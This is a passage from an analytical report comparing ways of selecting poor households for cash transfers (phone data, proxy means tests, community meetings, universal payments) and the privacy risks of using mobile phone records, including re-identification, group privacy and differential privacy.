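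The PMT result is a best case, because the researchers fitted the formula to a fresh local survey and included traits that are hard to verify, such as cash on hand. Even without these advantages, the scorecard found a share of the poor ten percentage points higher than phone data did. Innovations for Poverty Action had fitted it to a national survey from 2016–17. Interviewers had already asked eight of its ten questions when they listed the households, so GiveDirectly could have used it at little extra cost.

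The evidence that phone data beat community meetings is weaker. Residents ranked only their own neighbours, so comparing their rankings across the whole area assumes that every neighbourhood is equally poor. When the researchers instead looked for the poorest 21% within each neighbourhood, recall was 43% for the PMT, 28% for phone data and 26% for the meetings. The meetings also took place eight months after the consumption survey, so some households' circumstances had probably changed by the time their neighbours ranked them. The phone records began in the same month as the survey.

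### What communities may know about need

The organisers asked residents to rank "socio-economic status" rather than consumption, so some of the residents' apparent errors may reflect a different idea of need. Among households similar in consumption and other recorded traits, residents were about 12 percentage points more likely to select those headed by a widow or widower. Selections based on phone data and the PMT showed no such pattern, but were more likely to include households that spent much of their budget on food.

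*Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) describes an experiment in Indonesia in which communities seemed to judge people by what they could earn rather than what they currently had. Residents ranked widows as poorer, and educated people as richer, than their current living standards alone would suggest. There is a good argument for this approach, because a survey of last week's meals can't distinguish between people with different prospects. A widow who eats adequately because her brother sends food may have no way to replace that help if it stops, while an educated man who has just lost his job may soon find another.

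Community meetings in Indonesia were much better than a proxy means test (PMT) at identifying households that considered themselves poor, and only slightly worse at identifying those with low consumption. The researchers found no sign that local leaders had turned the process to their own advantage. Judging people by what they could earn, rather than what they do earn, also weakens the incentive to work less in order to qualify.

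The results from Bangladesh support this argument only in part. The meetings' rankings had a correlation of 0.20 with how well off households considered themselves, compared with 0.23 for phone data and 0.44 for the PMT. Residents at the meetings therefore weren't especially good at finding people who felt poor, though this comparison doesn't test whether they recognised poor earning prospects. Neighbours' private ratings, excluding each household's rating of itself, tracked consumption slightly better than the meetings' rankings did (0.23 against 0.15). Some of what people knew about their neighbours may have been lost in the public discussion.

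The researchers found no evidence that the meetings systematically excluded ethnic minorities or socially isolated households. But a meeting can't show whether the poorest family in one village is poorer than the tenth poorest in another, so a programme needs another method to divide its budget between places.

### Which method people considered fair

In October 2024, Aiken and colleagues surveyed 1,100 households in neighbourhoods that had received both kinds of payment. Of the respondents, 79% thought community selection was fair and 45% thought phone-based selection was fair. For satisfaction, 58% were satisfied or very satisfied with community selection, compared with 32% for phone-based selection. Comparing each person's answers about the two methods gave gaps of 35 points for fairness and 27 for satisfaction.

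The researchers list several reasons for caution. The phone-based payments were worth about $300 and the community ones $9, and missing out on the larger sum may cause more resentment. People had received the phone-based money nine months before the survey and the community money two months before. The team had explained almost nothing about the phone method, while community selection included a public meeting. The researchers also did not assign the methods at random, because the community payments went to neighbourhoods where GiveDirectly had already paid people chosen by phone score. Recipients also tended to prefer whichever method had paid them.

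The gap may therefore reflect secrecy as much as the use of phone data. In randomised comparisons of community selection with PMTs, people in Indonesia were more satisfied with community selection, but people in Niger were more likely to regard the PMT as legitimate. Nobody asked the Bangladeshi respondents about a PMT, so the survey can't show whether they would have preferred one to either method.

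### What screening costs

Money spent on finding poor households is no longer available to pay them. The Bangladesh team recorded these costs, and the last column applies them to 100,000 households:

| Method | Fixed costs | Cost per household screened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone data | $46,600 | About $0 | $46,600 |
| PMT | $52,900 | $1.25 | $177,900 |
| Community selection | $19,300 | $2.33 | $252,300 |

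The first two rows include $46,600 for the consumption survey that both models needed. The PMT was unusually cheap, since the median in published research is $4.00 per household. The figures leave out people's time, which, valued at local wages, would raise the cost of the PMT by about 9% and nearly double the cost of community selection for households that attend the meetings.

The phone figure leaves out more. It includes the consumption survey but not the researchers' time, and GiveDirectly reports that the operators did not charge for their work. It also treats screening another household as free, although interviewers in Bangladesh visited every household to collect phone numbers and register possible recipients. The $1.25 for the PMT is the cost of those same visits. If they are counted for the phone method too, it costs as much as the PMT and finds fewer poor households, so it is the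 worse choice at any budget. In their Afghan study, Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that asking for consent in person would bring the cost of phone targeting close to that of a PMT, while asking by phone would still save a good deal. The savings therefore depend on enrolling people remotely.

### Weighing accuracy against larger payments

To compare the methods, the researchers calculated how much good a fixed budget would do under each, adapting a framework from Hanna and Olken. First, they subtracted the cost of screening and divided the rest equally among recipients:

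payment = (budget − screening cost) / number of recipients

They then gave each household's consumption a value that rises more slowly as the household gets richer:

value = c^(1 − σ) / (1 − σ)

Here c is consumption, including any payment, and σ sets how quickly the value of extra money falls as consumption rises. With σ = 3, which both studies used, the formula becomes −1 / (2c²). This is always negative, but only the differences between results matter. An extra $1 a day adds about 19 times as much value for someone living on $2 a day as for someone living on $6.

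Finally, they added up the values for all households and compared each method with perfect targeting that costs nothing:

gain = (V with the method − V with no programme) / (V with perfect targeting − V with no programme)

The table applies this to a $5 million budget in each country.

| | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Households screened | 100,000 | 207,000 |
| Share paid | 21% | 29% |
| Payment with PMT | $229 | $78 |
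| Payment with phone data | $236 | $82 |
| **Gain with PMT** | **58.5%** | **65.7%** |
| **Gain with phone data** | **45.1%** | **68.1%** |
| Gain with community selection | 38.8% | Not tested |
| Gain with a lottery | 32.6% | 34.9% |

In Bangladesh, the phone method leaves $7 more for each recipient than the proxy means test (PMT), but the extra money doesn't make up for reaching fewer poor people. The $5 million budget is approximate, and 22,000 payments of $300 would come to $6.6 million. A larger budget would strengthen the case for the PMT, because screening would take a smaller share of it.

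### Why phone data came out ahead in Togo

The ranking of methods changes in Togo for two reasons. The same budget had to cover twice as many households, so screening used up more of it. Phone scores also came closer to the accuracy of the proxy means test there, with recall of 50%, compared with 63% for the proxy means test.

The researchers tested the Togo scores only on households they could match to phone records. In Bangladesh, they kept unmatched households in the test and ranked them last. Doing the same in Togo, where about a third of the sample was unmatched, would lower the phone method's result, and its lead is only 2.4 points. Paying everyone in the poorest cantons, which requires no phone records, achieved 61.8%.

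The study's cost figures for Togo are also inconsistent, in a way that favours the PMT, whereas the earlier assumption favours phone data. The study gives the screening cost as $4.00 per household, but its total of $311,650 is what a PMT would cost at $1.25 per household. At $4.00, the total would be about $881,000, which would reduce payments from $78 to about $69 and increase phone data's lead.

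### The budget at which the choice changes

The deciding figure is the budget divided by the number of households to be screened. Phone data give the larger gain below these amounts, and the PMT gives the larger gain above them:

| | PMT costs $1.25 per household | PMT costs $4.00 per household |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as in Bangladesh | $4 | $15 |
| Accuracy as in Togo | $31 | $51 |

Suppose a programme has $4 per household and pays 21% of households. If phone targeting costs nothing per household, each payment can be $4 / 0.21, or about $19. A proxy means test (PMT) costing $1.25 per household leaves $2.75 / 0.21, or about $13. With the accuracy found in Bangladesh, the two methods do equally well at this budget, because the PMT's better targeting makes up for payments that are almost a third smaller. At $50 per household, the same PMT takes 2.5% of the budget.

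The thresholds depend heavily on the accuracy of the phone model. In simulations for Bangladesh with a $4.00 PMT, increasing the correlation between phone scores and consumption from 0.20 to 0.40 raised the threshold from $15 to $40. A programme therefore needs to know how accurate the model is for its own population before it can use the thresholds.

The choice depends on the budget per household as well as the size of the population. In one version of their abstract, Aiken and colleagues describe phone targeting as more cost-effective for national-scale programmes, but a national programme with a large budget per household would still do better with a proxy means test (PMT).

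The researchers applied the $15 and $51 thresholds to the cash-assistance budgets of 95 countries:

- In 66 countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan, the budget favoured a PMT under both sets of assumptions.
- In 10, including Togo, Madagascar and Tanzania, it favoured phone data under both.
- In 19, including Kenya, Ethiopia and Rwanda, the answer depended on whether accuracy was like Bangladesh's or like Togo's.

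With the same budgets, the cheaper $1.25 PMT would be the better choice in 76 countries and phone data in 7. In another 12, the choice would depend on the assumptions.

The count treats each country's entire cash-assistance budget as one programme that screens every household. In Bangladesh, all the programmes together have at least $46 per household in the country, but a typical programme has $0.73 to $7.59, which would favour phone data if a PMT cost $4.00. Using the combined budget makes more sense where several programmes choose recipients from one registry, as in Indonesia and Peru, because they can share the cost of the survey.

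The calculation also assumes a single round of payments. If a programme uses the same PMT scores for three years, a $4.00 survey costs $1.33 a year, which favours the PMT. But the scores lose accuracy as they age, by nine percentage points a year in the Bangladesh study and 1.7 points in the 2023 version of *Moving targets*.

### When combining methods helps

Combining methods should find more of the poor if each method misses different people. It did in Aiken and colleagues' study of a government programme for "ultra-poor" households in Afghanistan. To qualify, a household had to be ranked as extremely poor in a community exercise and meet at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man who earned an income or having school-age children in paid work. Only 6% of households in the study villages qualified.

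The researchers matched 535 surveyed households to one operator's records. The survey had deliberately included extra ultra-poor households, and 146 of the 535 were ultra-poor. Each method selected 146 households.

| Method | Ultra-poor households found | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone data | 62 | 42% | 0.68 |
| Consumption | 66 | 45% | 0.71 |
| Asset index | 71 | 49% | 0.73 |
| All three combined | 80 | 55% | 0.78 |
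| Random choice | About 40 | 27% | 0.50 |

Each recall figure has a standard error of about four points, so the differences between the first three methods could be due to chance. More importantly, phone data nearly matched consumption data only in predicting the programme's own label, which was itself weakly related to consumption. Phone models trained to predict consumption or assets directly performed poorly. The study is therefore not evidence that phone data can replace a consumption survey.

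The figures also leave out households without phones. When the researchers added these households and ranked them last, the AUC fell to 0.51, hardly better than guessing. Ranking them first restored it to 0.68, but households without phones outnumbered the places available, so the programme would have become a lottery among them. If the rule were permanent, it would also encourage people to hide or give up their phones. At a quota close to the programme's real one, about 5.5%, every method, including the combined one, missed more than 80% of the ultra-poor.

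In Bangladesh, combining phone data with other data didn't help. A model with both the phone features and the PMT traits had a recall of 50%, compared with 52% for the PMT alone. Replacing the least poor households selected by the PMT with those that looked poorest in the phone data didn't help either. Adding the community rankings to the phone features raised recall only from 32% to 34%.

Much of the difference is probably due to what each study tried to predict. The Afghan label combined several kinds of hardship, and neither the asset index nor consumption was designed to predict it, so each source could add information the others lacked. The Bangladeshi PMT already used 45 traits to predict the outcome being tested. A programme should therefore collect a second kind of data only if a trial shows that it improves selection under that programme's own definition of need. Consumption, one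 of the three data sources combined in Afghanistan, is also too expensive to measure for every applicant.

### The case for paying everyone

Supporters of a *universal basic income*, a fixed payment to everyone regardless of income, want governments to stop trying to identify the poor. Every targeting method in this section leaves out many poor people because of errors those people can't see or correct, whereas a payment to everyone leaves nobody out because of a wrong score. The rule is also simple enough that a widow would know she was entitled to the money even if an official told her she wasn't on the list.

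Supporters of universal payments add that the government saves the cost of screening, and that people don't lose the payment when they earn more. A guaranteed income may also let a farmer risk planting a crop that usually pays better but sometimes fails. Rich people receive the money too, but if tax rates are flat or rise with income, they pay back more than they receive. Voters may also support a larger budget if they receive the payment themselves.

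A *category-based* payment goes to everyone in a group that officials can easily identify, such as young children or people over 65. It costs less than paying everyone and needs no poverty score. Applicants can check for themselves whether they qualify, so they can tell when an official has wrongly refused them. But it excludes poor households with nobody in the group and includes rich ones that have someone in it.

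Hanna and Olken compared universal and targeted payments using survey data from 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They built proxy means tests from the traits that the two governments used, then held the budget fixed and varied the share of households paid. They measured welfare with the calculation later adapted for Bangladesh. Paying about 19% of households in Indonesia and 18% in Peru produced the highest total welfare, well above that from paying everyone.

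The main reason to target payments rather than pay everyone is that each recipient gets more. A budget that gives $100 to each of 19% of households would give only $19 to each if every household were paid. Ending the targeting surveys would add little to that amount, because they cost 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. Governments also can't easily use taxes to recover money from people who don't need it, because 87.5% of workers in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earn too little to pay income tax.

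The programmes ranked best in these simulations excluded 58% of the target group in Indonesia and 52% in Peru. About a quarter of the households they paid were outside the target group. The formula still ranked them best because the poor households they did pay received much larger sums. Someone who believes that every poor person has a right to support could reasonably reject the formula.

### What the welfare simulations leave out

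Hanna and Olken acknowledge that their simulation fixes the budget, so it can't show whether a universal payment would attract more money, and that it gives no weight to treating similar people alike. At PMT cut-offs where 30 to 40% of households outside the target group received payments, households with similar living standards got opposite results about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia.

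The simulation also assumes that officials follow the list. In an Indonesian experiment, the government posted identification cards to people entitled to subsidised rice, instead of only telling village heads who was eligible. Villages where people had cards received 26% more of the rice. A universal entitlement may prevent some of these losses because everyone knows they qualify. The simulation covers only a single moment, although people move in and out of poverty between surveys. Even a universal payment would miss some people, because many countries lack a complete list of residents or a reliable way to pay them all.

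*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* helps to show how much political support might matter. It estimates that reducing extreme poverty from 12% to 1% in 23 countries would cost $170 billion a year under the best policy that targets payments using traits recorded in household surveys. This is 19% of the cost of giving everyone an income at the poverty line, but that comparison overstates the advantage of targeting, because most people need less than the full amount to escape poverty. A smaller universal payment, set in each country to achieve the same result, would cost about $327 billion.

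Real programmes usually pay every recipient the same amount, which would raise the cost of targeting to $243 billion. A universal payment would therefore need a budget about a third larger to reduce poverty as much. It could match simple targeting if paying everyone won enough support for that larger budget. In some of the poorest countries, such as Malawi, universal payments cost little more than the best targeted policy, because a large share of the population needs the money.

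These simulations used survey traits, which generally predict consumption better than phone data do, so the case against paying everyone is generally weaker when phone data are used for targeting. The Bangladesh study didn't test a universal payment, but the gain from one would be at least the 32.6% from its lottery, because under the same formula, dividing a budget equally among all households does at least as well as giving larger payments to a random 21% of them. The gain from phone targeting was 45.1%, so its advantage over a universal payment was at most 12.5 percentage points, before accounting for any of the omissions above. None of these studies tested category-based payments.

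### Working out the choice for one programme

Suppose a ministry has $20 million for 2 million households, or $10 each, and plans to pay 20% of them. It could pay:

- $50 to each recipient if it uses phone data and screening costs nothing per household;
- $45 if it has to spend $1 per household on calls to explain the scheme and ask for consent;
- $30 if it runs a PMT at $4 per household;
- $10 to every household if it doesn't target at all.

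With a budget of $10 per household, phone data do better than a PMT survey costing $4 per household, at the accuracy found in either Bangladesh or Togo. If the ministry uses a single PMT survey to make the same payments every year for three years, the budget rises to $30 per household while the survey still costs $4. The PMT then does better with Bangladesh's accuracy, and phone data do better with Togo's. The ministry would have to test a phone model on its own population, including people without phones, to know which case applies.

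An emergency may rule out a new survey. Aiken and colleagues estimate that a phone model takes a few weeks to train, while a PMT typically takes many months. But in Bangladesh, nine months passed between the start of the household listing and the first phone-based payments, and GiveDirectly reports that operators took longer than expected to provide data. A ministry that doesn't already have an agreement with operators may be able to act sooner by paying everyone in the worst-affected areas.

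A ministry with more time can reduce the cost of a PMT by asking people to apply. In another Indonesian experiment that Hanna and Olken describe, households had to apply and answer the PMT questions, which took about three hours in all. Many better-off families didn't apply, and recipients were about 20% poorer than under automatic screening. The government could also skip home visits to applicants who failed the first test. The process has to stay simple, because a complicated form may deter people who struggle to read it, many of whom are poor.

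## Protecting people and groups from identification and misuse

Scoring a household's poverty from phone records uses months of data on its movements and contacts, while a proxy means test uses what the household tells an interviewer about its roof, livestock and children. Operators and researchers usually try to protect people by removing names and phone numbers, but a person's movements can identify them almost as well as a name.

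### Why records without names are not anonymous

Before sharing records, an operator typically replaces each phone number with a random code and keeps the list that links the two, which is called *pseudonymisation*. Blondel and colleagues describe this as common practice, along with a contract that forbids the recipient from passing the data on. All of a person's calls still carry the same code, so the pattern of places and times remains in the data.

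Suppose a man is looking for his former wife in such a file. He knows that she phoned from the market at eight on Monday, and 3,000 codes were recorded at the market tower in that hour. Of those, 90 were also recorded at the tower near the clinic on Tuesday, when she had an appointment, and only one of them was recorded in her sister's village on Saturday. He can then use the other records under that code to find the tower nearest her new home.

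*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) measured how often such a search could succeed, using location records for 1.5 million people. The researchers picked a few random points, each a place and a time, from a person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained them all. Four points singled out 95% of people. *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues, 2018) cites this result as evidence that removing names is not enough to make phone records anonymous.

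The 95% figure applies only when the attacker already knows four correct places and times at which the person used a phone, so it is not the success rate of real attacks. A stranger rarely knows that much, but a relative, an employer or the police may.

Two locations can be enough to single out a person in mobile phone data. Blondel and colleagues describe research by Zang and Bolot on a network of 25 million people, in which up to 35% of users could be singled out by the two towers they used most, probably near home and work. Giving everyone a new code each day cut this to 3%, but a poverty model needs months of behaviour under one code, so daily changes would make the data useless for that purpose.

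Khaled El Emam, a privacy researcher, objected that such studies used small datasets, and that in a large one other people would share the same points. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of some 20 million people. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this with three months of call records for a million people. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. Four points singled out 98% of the full million.

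El Emam's method assumes that everyone in the large dataset is either unique or has exactly one double. Someone with a double looks unique in a smaller sample whenever the double is left out. If u is the share of people who are unique in the large dataset, and the sample contains a fraction f of everyone, then

share unique in the sample = u + (1 − u)(1 − f)

Two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000 from a population of one million. The method estimated the share singled out in the full population, u, from 0.86 = u + (1 − u) × 0.8, where 0.8 is the fraction of the population outside the sample. This gives u = 0.30, but the true share was about 0.70, so the method greatly overstated how well a larger population protects people from identification.

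For whole countries, Farzanehfar and colleagues had to use a statistical model, which predicts that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. A separate calculation gives a minimum of 22%. The model's exact predictions need caution because it gives 99% for 20 million people, slightly above the 98% measured among one million, although the share can only fall as a dataset grows. When the researchers varied the model's inputs, the result for 20 million ranged from 43% to 100%. But even the 22% minimum is far above the 5% risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

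Making times and places less precise reduces the risk of identification only slowly. For its first research challenge, in Côte d'Ivoire, Orange gave more than 150 teams four separate datasets with different levels of detail. Blondel and colleagues wrote that this guaranteed users' anonymity. According to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, Sharad and Danezis later found the challenge data's anonymisation inadequate.

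### How a map without names can expose a group

Suppose a ministry publishes a map of average predicted wealth around each phone tower. One riverside area has 4,000 subscribers, nearly all from a minority that settled there after fleeing another province, and the map shows it as the poorest in the district. Nobody could identify an individual from the map, but a lender could use it to refuse everyone with a riverside address, a politician could call the residents a burden, and an armed group could see where the minority lives. Averaging over more subscribers would protect each person better, but it would also make the estimate of the group's wealth more reliable.

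Mobile phone data can reveal information about groups as well as individuals, a problem known as group privacy. According to openDemocracy, a political commentary website, Orange's basic traffic data from Côte d'Ivoire were enough to draw conclusions about divisions by ethnicity, language, religion or politics. A poverty map adds a judgement about who is poor. The risk is greater when ethnicity is one of the model's inputs, as it was in Sri Lanka.

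The data governance scholar Linnet Taylor argues in *No place to hide?* (2016) that phone data show people's movements in new detail, which creates two risks: policymakers overlook groups that the data miss, and analysts may misread the groups they can see. Data collected for a benign purpose may also be used for a less benign one, which Taylor calls "function creep". An aid agency could use a map of people fleeing a conflict to send food, but a government could use the same map to stop them at the border. *Safety in Numbers?* (Taylor, 2016) adds that large datasets tend to move between uses and stay in circulation for a long time.

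The main objection to withholding phone data is that doing so can also harm poor people. De Montjoye and colleagues report that at the height of the West African Ebola epidemic, qualified researchers, including some of the paper's authors, could not get phone data in time to study how people were moving. Privacy was one of the main reasons given. They show that access was delayed, but not how many infections the data would have prevented. Taylor's argument also counts invisibility as a harm, so it doesn't imply that having no data is safe.

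The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular map than in general. The ministry in the example can use the tower-level map to send money to the riverside area but publish only district averages. This would make it harder for the public to check where the money went, so an independent auditor should see the detailed map.

People whose data are used may also worry about different harms than privacy specialists do. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) reports interviews in rural Togo, where villagers, like specialists, wanted to allow helpful uses of phone data and prevent harmful ones. But the specialists tended to stress surveillance and the concentration of power, while the villagers raised other kinds of harm. A programme that consults only specialists may therefore overlook harms that concern the people it maps.

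### How data reach people who would misuse them

The documented cases below show several ways that phone records and aid data can reach people who might misuse them. None involved a phone-based poverty score, but such scores, or the records behind them, could be exposed in the same ways.

Leaks are the simplest risk. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war, migration or disaster. The data came from case files, not phone records. If a cash programme's list leaked, thieves and fraudsters could learn who had just received money, and on which phone number.

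After food protests in 2008, Egyptian authorities obtained call and text records from private companies and used them to find and convict protesters, according to openDemocracy. Operators hold such records whether or not an aid programme uses them, but a poverty project can add to the danger by creating a second copy or by giving officials ready-made summaries of where people live and how they move.

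Laws that require people to register their SIM cards make it easier to connect a phone number to a name. Privacy International's *With New Promise Comes New Perils* counted 48 African countries with such laws, at a time when only 10 countries on the continent had data protection laws. It warned that governments could match the numbers with other databases to find political opponents or people with HIV.

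Taylor is concerned that governments could use phone data to track and control migrants. The clearest example of a similar use involves refugee registration data, which included biometrics, from the district where GiveDirectly later tested phone-based targeting. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had collected Rohingya refugees' personal data in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had passed data on to Myanmar, the country they had fled, to assess who might return. The agency replied that it had explained the purpose and asked for consent.

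A hostile force that takes over a country can also seize its databases. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Taliban controlled systems that held Afghans' biometric data and that foreign governments had helped to build. For phone records, this remains a fear. New America, a US research institute, quotes a warning about what Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's former ruler, would have done with such data. One operator's Afghan records, used in a privacy study discussed below, covered about 7 million people in 2020, the year before the Taliban took power. Keeping such records with the operator doesn't protect people if a hostile force takes over the company.

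Companies already routinely reuse phone data for commercial purposes. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Blumenstock, 2024) studies a Nigerian platform that makes loans of about $10 and uses phone behaviour, such as the volume of international calls, to predict who will repay. It cites an estimate that lenders have used phone metadata to decide on loans for hundreds of millions of people. Such lending can help people without a bank account, but it has also led to abuse. In 2023 Kenya's data protection regulator fined the company behind two lending apps after people complained of threatening messages and calls, though that case involved contact details rather than mobile operators' records.

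The specific fear for aid recipients is that their poverty scores will reach lenders. A score that marks an applicant as poor helps her get aid, but it could also lead a lender to refuse her a loan.

### Limiting what leaves the operator

Researchers don't protect data consistently. *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research* (2024) reviewed 118 papers that used 149 datasets on people's movements, and found that they had not all followed a set of guidelines on handling data. De Montjoye and colleagues propose four arrangements for sharing phone data:

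| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release | An altered copy of individual records, under contract | Someone matches known places and times to a record |
| Pre-computed indicators | Finished figures for people or areas | The figures expose a group |
| Remote access | Supervised use of records on the operator's server, with only totals leaving it | A user looks up a particular person |
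| Question and answer | Answers to approved questions | Someone breaks into the server |

With the last two, the operator keeps control of the records, so it can cut off a user who breaks the rules, which it can't do once it has handed over a copy.

All four arrangements are meant for projects that ultimately need only statistics about groups. De Montjoye and colleagues explicitly exclude uses that need information on identifiable individuals, such as loans. A poverty map can therefore fit one of the four, but a programme that pays people according to their individual scores can't, because someone has to link each score to a phone number.

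### The Bangladesh protocol

The cash programme in Cox's Bazar tried to solve this problem by dividing the information among several organisations. According to the privacy appendix by Aiken and colleagues, it worked as follows:

1. Surveyed households gave consent, and the telecoms regulator gave the project permission to use their phone data.
2. The researchers sent the operators a list of phone numbers and the code for computing 1,578 features.
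3. Operator staff who already had access to call records ran the code on their own premises.
4. The operators joined the features to encrypted survey answers and removed identifying details.
5. They placed the result on an isolated server at a2i, a government body, where the researchers did all their analysis.
6. After the model had selected households, a2i sent the operators their phone numbers in coded form. The operators decoded the numbers and gave them to GiveDirectly, which made the payments.

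The purpose was to prevent anyone from seeing all the data. The operators had the call records and phone numbers but could not read the survey answers. The researchers had collected the phone numbers during the household listing, but they and the government saw the phone-data features and survey answers together only in a file without phone numbers.

This design is much safer than sending raw records to a university. But the study contradicts itself on the most important point, which is what data the researchers could see. The privacy appendix states that they never had access to raw call records, while another appendix states that the operators gave them pseudonymised records that included towers, times and coded contacts. If the second account is right, someone could have searched the records for a person's known places and times, as in the example of the former wife. An agency that commissions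 a similar project should ask for a log of every file that leaves an operator.

The data on the government server were also not fully anonymous, although the researchers describe them that way. The server's operators could return a coded number for each selected household, so some link between the data and real people must have remained. The survey answers could identify people even without a phone number. Neighbours might recognise a disabled widow with six children and a fishing boat, for example.

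The protection then depends on who can link the codes back to phone numbers. If a project creates the codes with a public formula alone, anyone can apply the formula to every possible number and look for matches. A country whose mobile numbers have nine variable digits has at most a billion of them, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. Using a secret key in the formula, one of the options de Montjoye and colleagues list for creating new codes, prevents anyone without the key from running this search. The organisation that holds the features should not hold the key.

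The last step created another risk because, when the operators decoded the list, they could work out which of their customers the programme had classified as poor. A contract can forbid them to use this information for marketing or lending, but the protocol does not technically prevent it.

The protocol also doesn't mention deletion. A programme can't delete everything immediately, because a rejected applicant may need the data to challenge the decision. After a fixed period, it could delete the features of people who have no open appeal and keep only what auditors need. Collecting less data also helps. Kohli and Blumenstock's simulation for Togo used ten features, so a programme should test how much accuracy it would lose with a short list before asking operators for 1,578.

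### How differential privacy works

Publishing only averages doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose an area has 20 subscribers with an average wealth score of 0.50. One moves away, the other 19 scores stay the same, and the next month's average is 0.55. The totals are 20 × 0.50 = 10.00 and 19 × 0.55 = 10.45, so the person who left had a score of −0.45.

*Differential privacy* prevents such calculations by adding random noise to published results, so that no single person or event can change them much. For two datasets that differ in only one entry, every possible result must satisfy

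Pr(result with the entry) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it)

and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

The table uses the example of a published count of trips from one district to another. It assumes that, before seeing the count, an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain woman made the trip on Monday. It shows the most the count could raise that estimate, and how much noise the method adds to the count.

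| ε | Typical noise (standard deviation) | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 trips | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 trips | 62% |
| 1 | 1.4 trips | 73% |
| 7 | 0.2 trips | 99.9% |

An error of 14 trips hardly matters in a count of 5,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless. Detailed maps and maps of thinly populated areas rely on small counts, so they lose the most accuracy.

*Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock, 2023) tested this method on call records from Afghanistan and Rwanda. The researchers added noise to daily counts of trips between areas, set every result below 15 to zero, and checked whether officials would have made the same decisions. In a simulated epidemic with ε at 0.5, 96 to 99% of decisions about restrictions were the same for provinces, but only 72 to 91% for the smaller districts. After a battle or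 an earthquake, an aid agency choosing three areas from the noisy data would have picked 90 to 100% of those it would have chosen from the original data.

The guarantee in these tests covers a single trip, and the privacy losses from each trip add up. The average Afghan subscriber made 14 trips between provinces in the 305 days of the epidemic simulation, for a total loss of 14 × 0.5 = 7. Kohli and colleagues interpret this to mean that an attacker can learn at most seven times as much about a person as they could without that person's data. By the standard definition, however, the limit is e⁷, or about 1,100 times, which is almost no guarantee (see the last row of the table). A trader who travels every week would have even less protection. But over the seven days after the battle, the average total loss for provinces was 0.13, which is strong protection.

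Because a privacy guarantee describes the worst case, the researchers also simulated an attack to work out whose trips were in the data. The attack had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.63 on the original counts, and adding noise reduced the AUC by no more than 3%. The original counts therefore revealed fairly little about individuals, at least to this attack, and the noise gave little further protection against it.

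Differential privacy doesn't protect groups, because its definition allows people to learn about a population. The map in the earlier example could meet that definition and still mark the riverside minority as the poorest people in the district.

### Why the method conflicts with choosing individuals

Differential privacy limits how much a decision can depend on any one person's data, but an eligibility decision has to depend on the applicant's own data. Suppose a programme wants to accept an applicant with 99% probability if her record is a poor person's and 1% if it is a rich person's. The first probability is 99 times the second, so e^ε must be at least 99 and ε at least 4.6. At ε = 4.6, an attacker who learns that she was accepted could go from 50% to 99% sure that her record is a poor person's.

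Kohli and Blumenstock tested how protecting privacy would affect the targeting of aid in Togo. They used phone features and consumption data for about 4,200 people, simulated a programme that paid the poorest 29%, and scaled the results to 4.95 million adults. Protecting the features with ordinary differential privacy, or with a method that makes each person's record identical to several others, reduced accuracy by 4.7 to 9.7%. That would wrongly exclude an additional 115,000 to 240,000 poor adults, or 8 to 17% of the poor adults in the simulation. The counts are probably too high, because the scaling counted every adult as a phone user.

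They then proposed a compromise called *targeted differential privacy*. It hides differences only between people whose records are within a distance B of each other, so a model can still tell very different people apart. On the scale they used, two records can differ by at most 2, so setting B to 2 gives ordinary differential privacy. The table compares the results for Togo. The protection scores run from 0 to 1 and come from simulated attacks. Some are calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report.

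| | No added noise | Targeted, B = 0.25 | Ordinary differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional poor adults excluded | 0 | 2,000 | 115,000 |
| Protection against singling out a person's record | About 0.01 | About 0.87 | About 1 |
| Protection against telling likely from unlikely values | 0 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

With the compromise, privacy protection causes far fewer people to be wrongly excluded. The estimate of 2,000 additional errors corresponds to fewer than two people in the survey, so the true number could be zero or several times higher. The formal guarantee is also weak. The total ε in the experiments was between 2.5 and 4, and at 4 an attacker who was 50% sure of a guess could become 98% sure, even for the similar records that the method is meant to hide. The evidence that the method protects people therefore comes mainly from the simulated attacks, and a different attack might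 succeed.

The low score in the last row is hard to avoid, because a programme that pays poor people has to distinguish them from richer ones. Noise can hide much of the phone behaviour that a score is based on, but anyone who obtains the list of recipients still learns whom the programme considers poor. Kohli and Blumenstock present their method as an addition to privacy laws and policies, not a replacement. A programme that adopts it still has to restrict who can see the list and set a date for destroying it.

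## Consent, explanation and the correction of wrong decisions

Technical safeguards can keep outsiders away from people's phone records, but they don't ensure that those people agreed to be scored or can do anything about a wrong score. In Togo and Bangladesh, survey respondents had more say over their data than most of the people whose phone records the programmes used.

### Who agreed to what

In Togo, Aiken and colleagues obtained informed consent from everyone in their phone survey before linking the answers to phone records. But they had already used phone records to identify and call subscribers who probably lived in the eligible cantons. They also used phone features from people who did not complete the survey to weight the survey answers, so someone who declined the interview still contributed phone data to the study.

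The statement about consent covers only the phone survey. The national simulation used data from 4,171 households in an earlier survey, whose interviewers had asked for phone numbers so they could contact people again.

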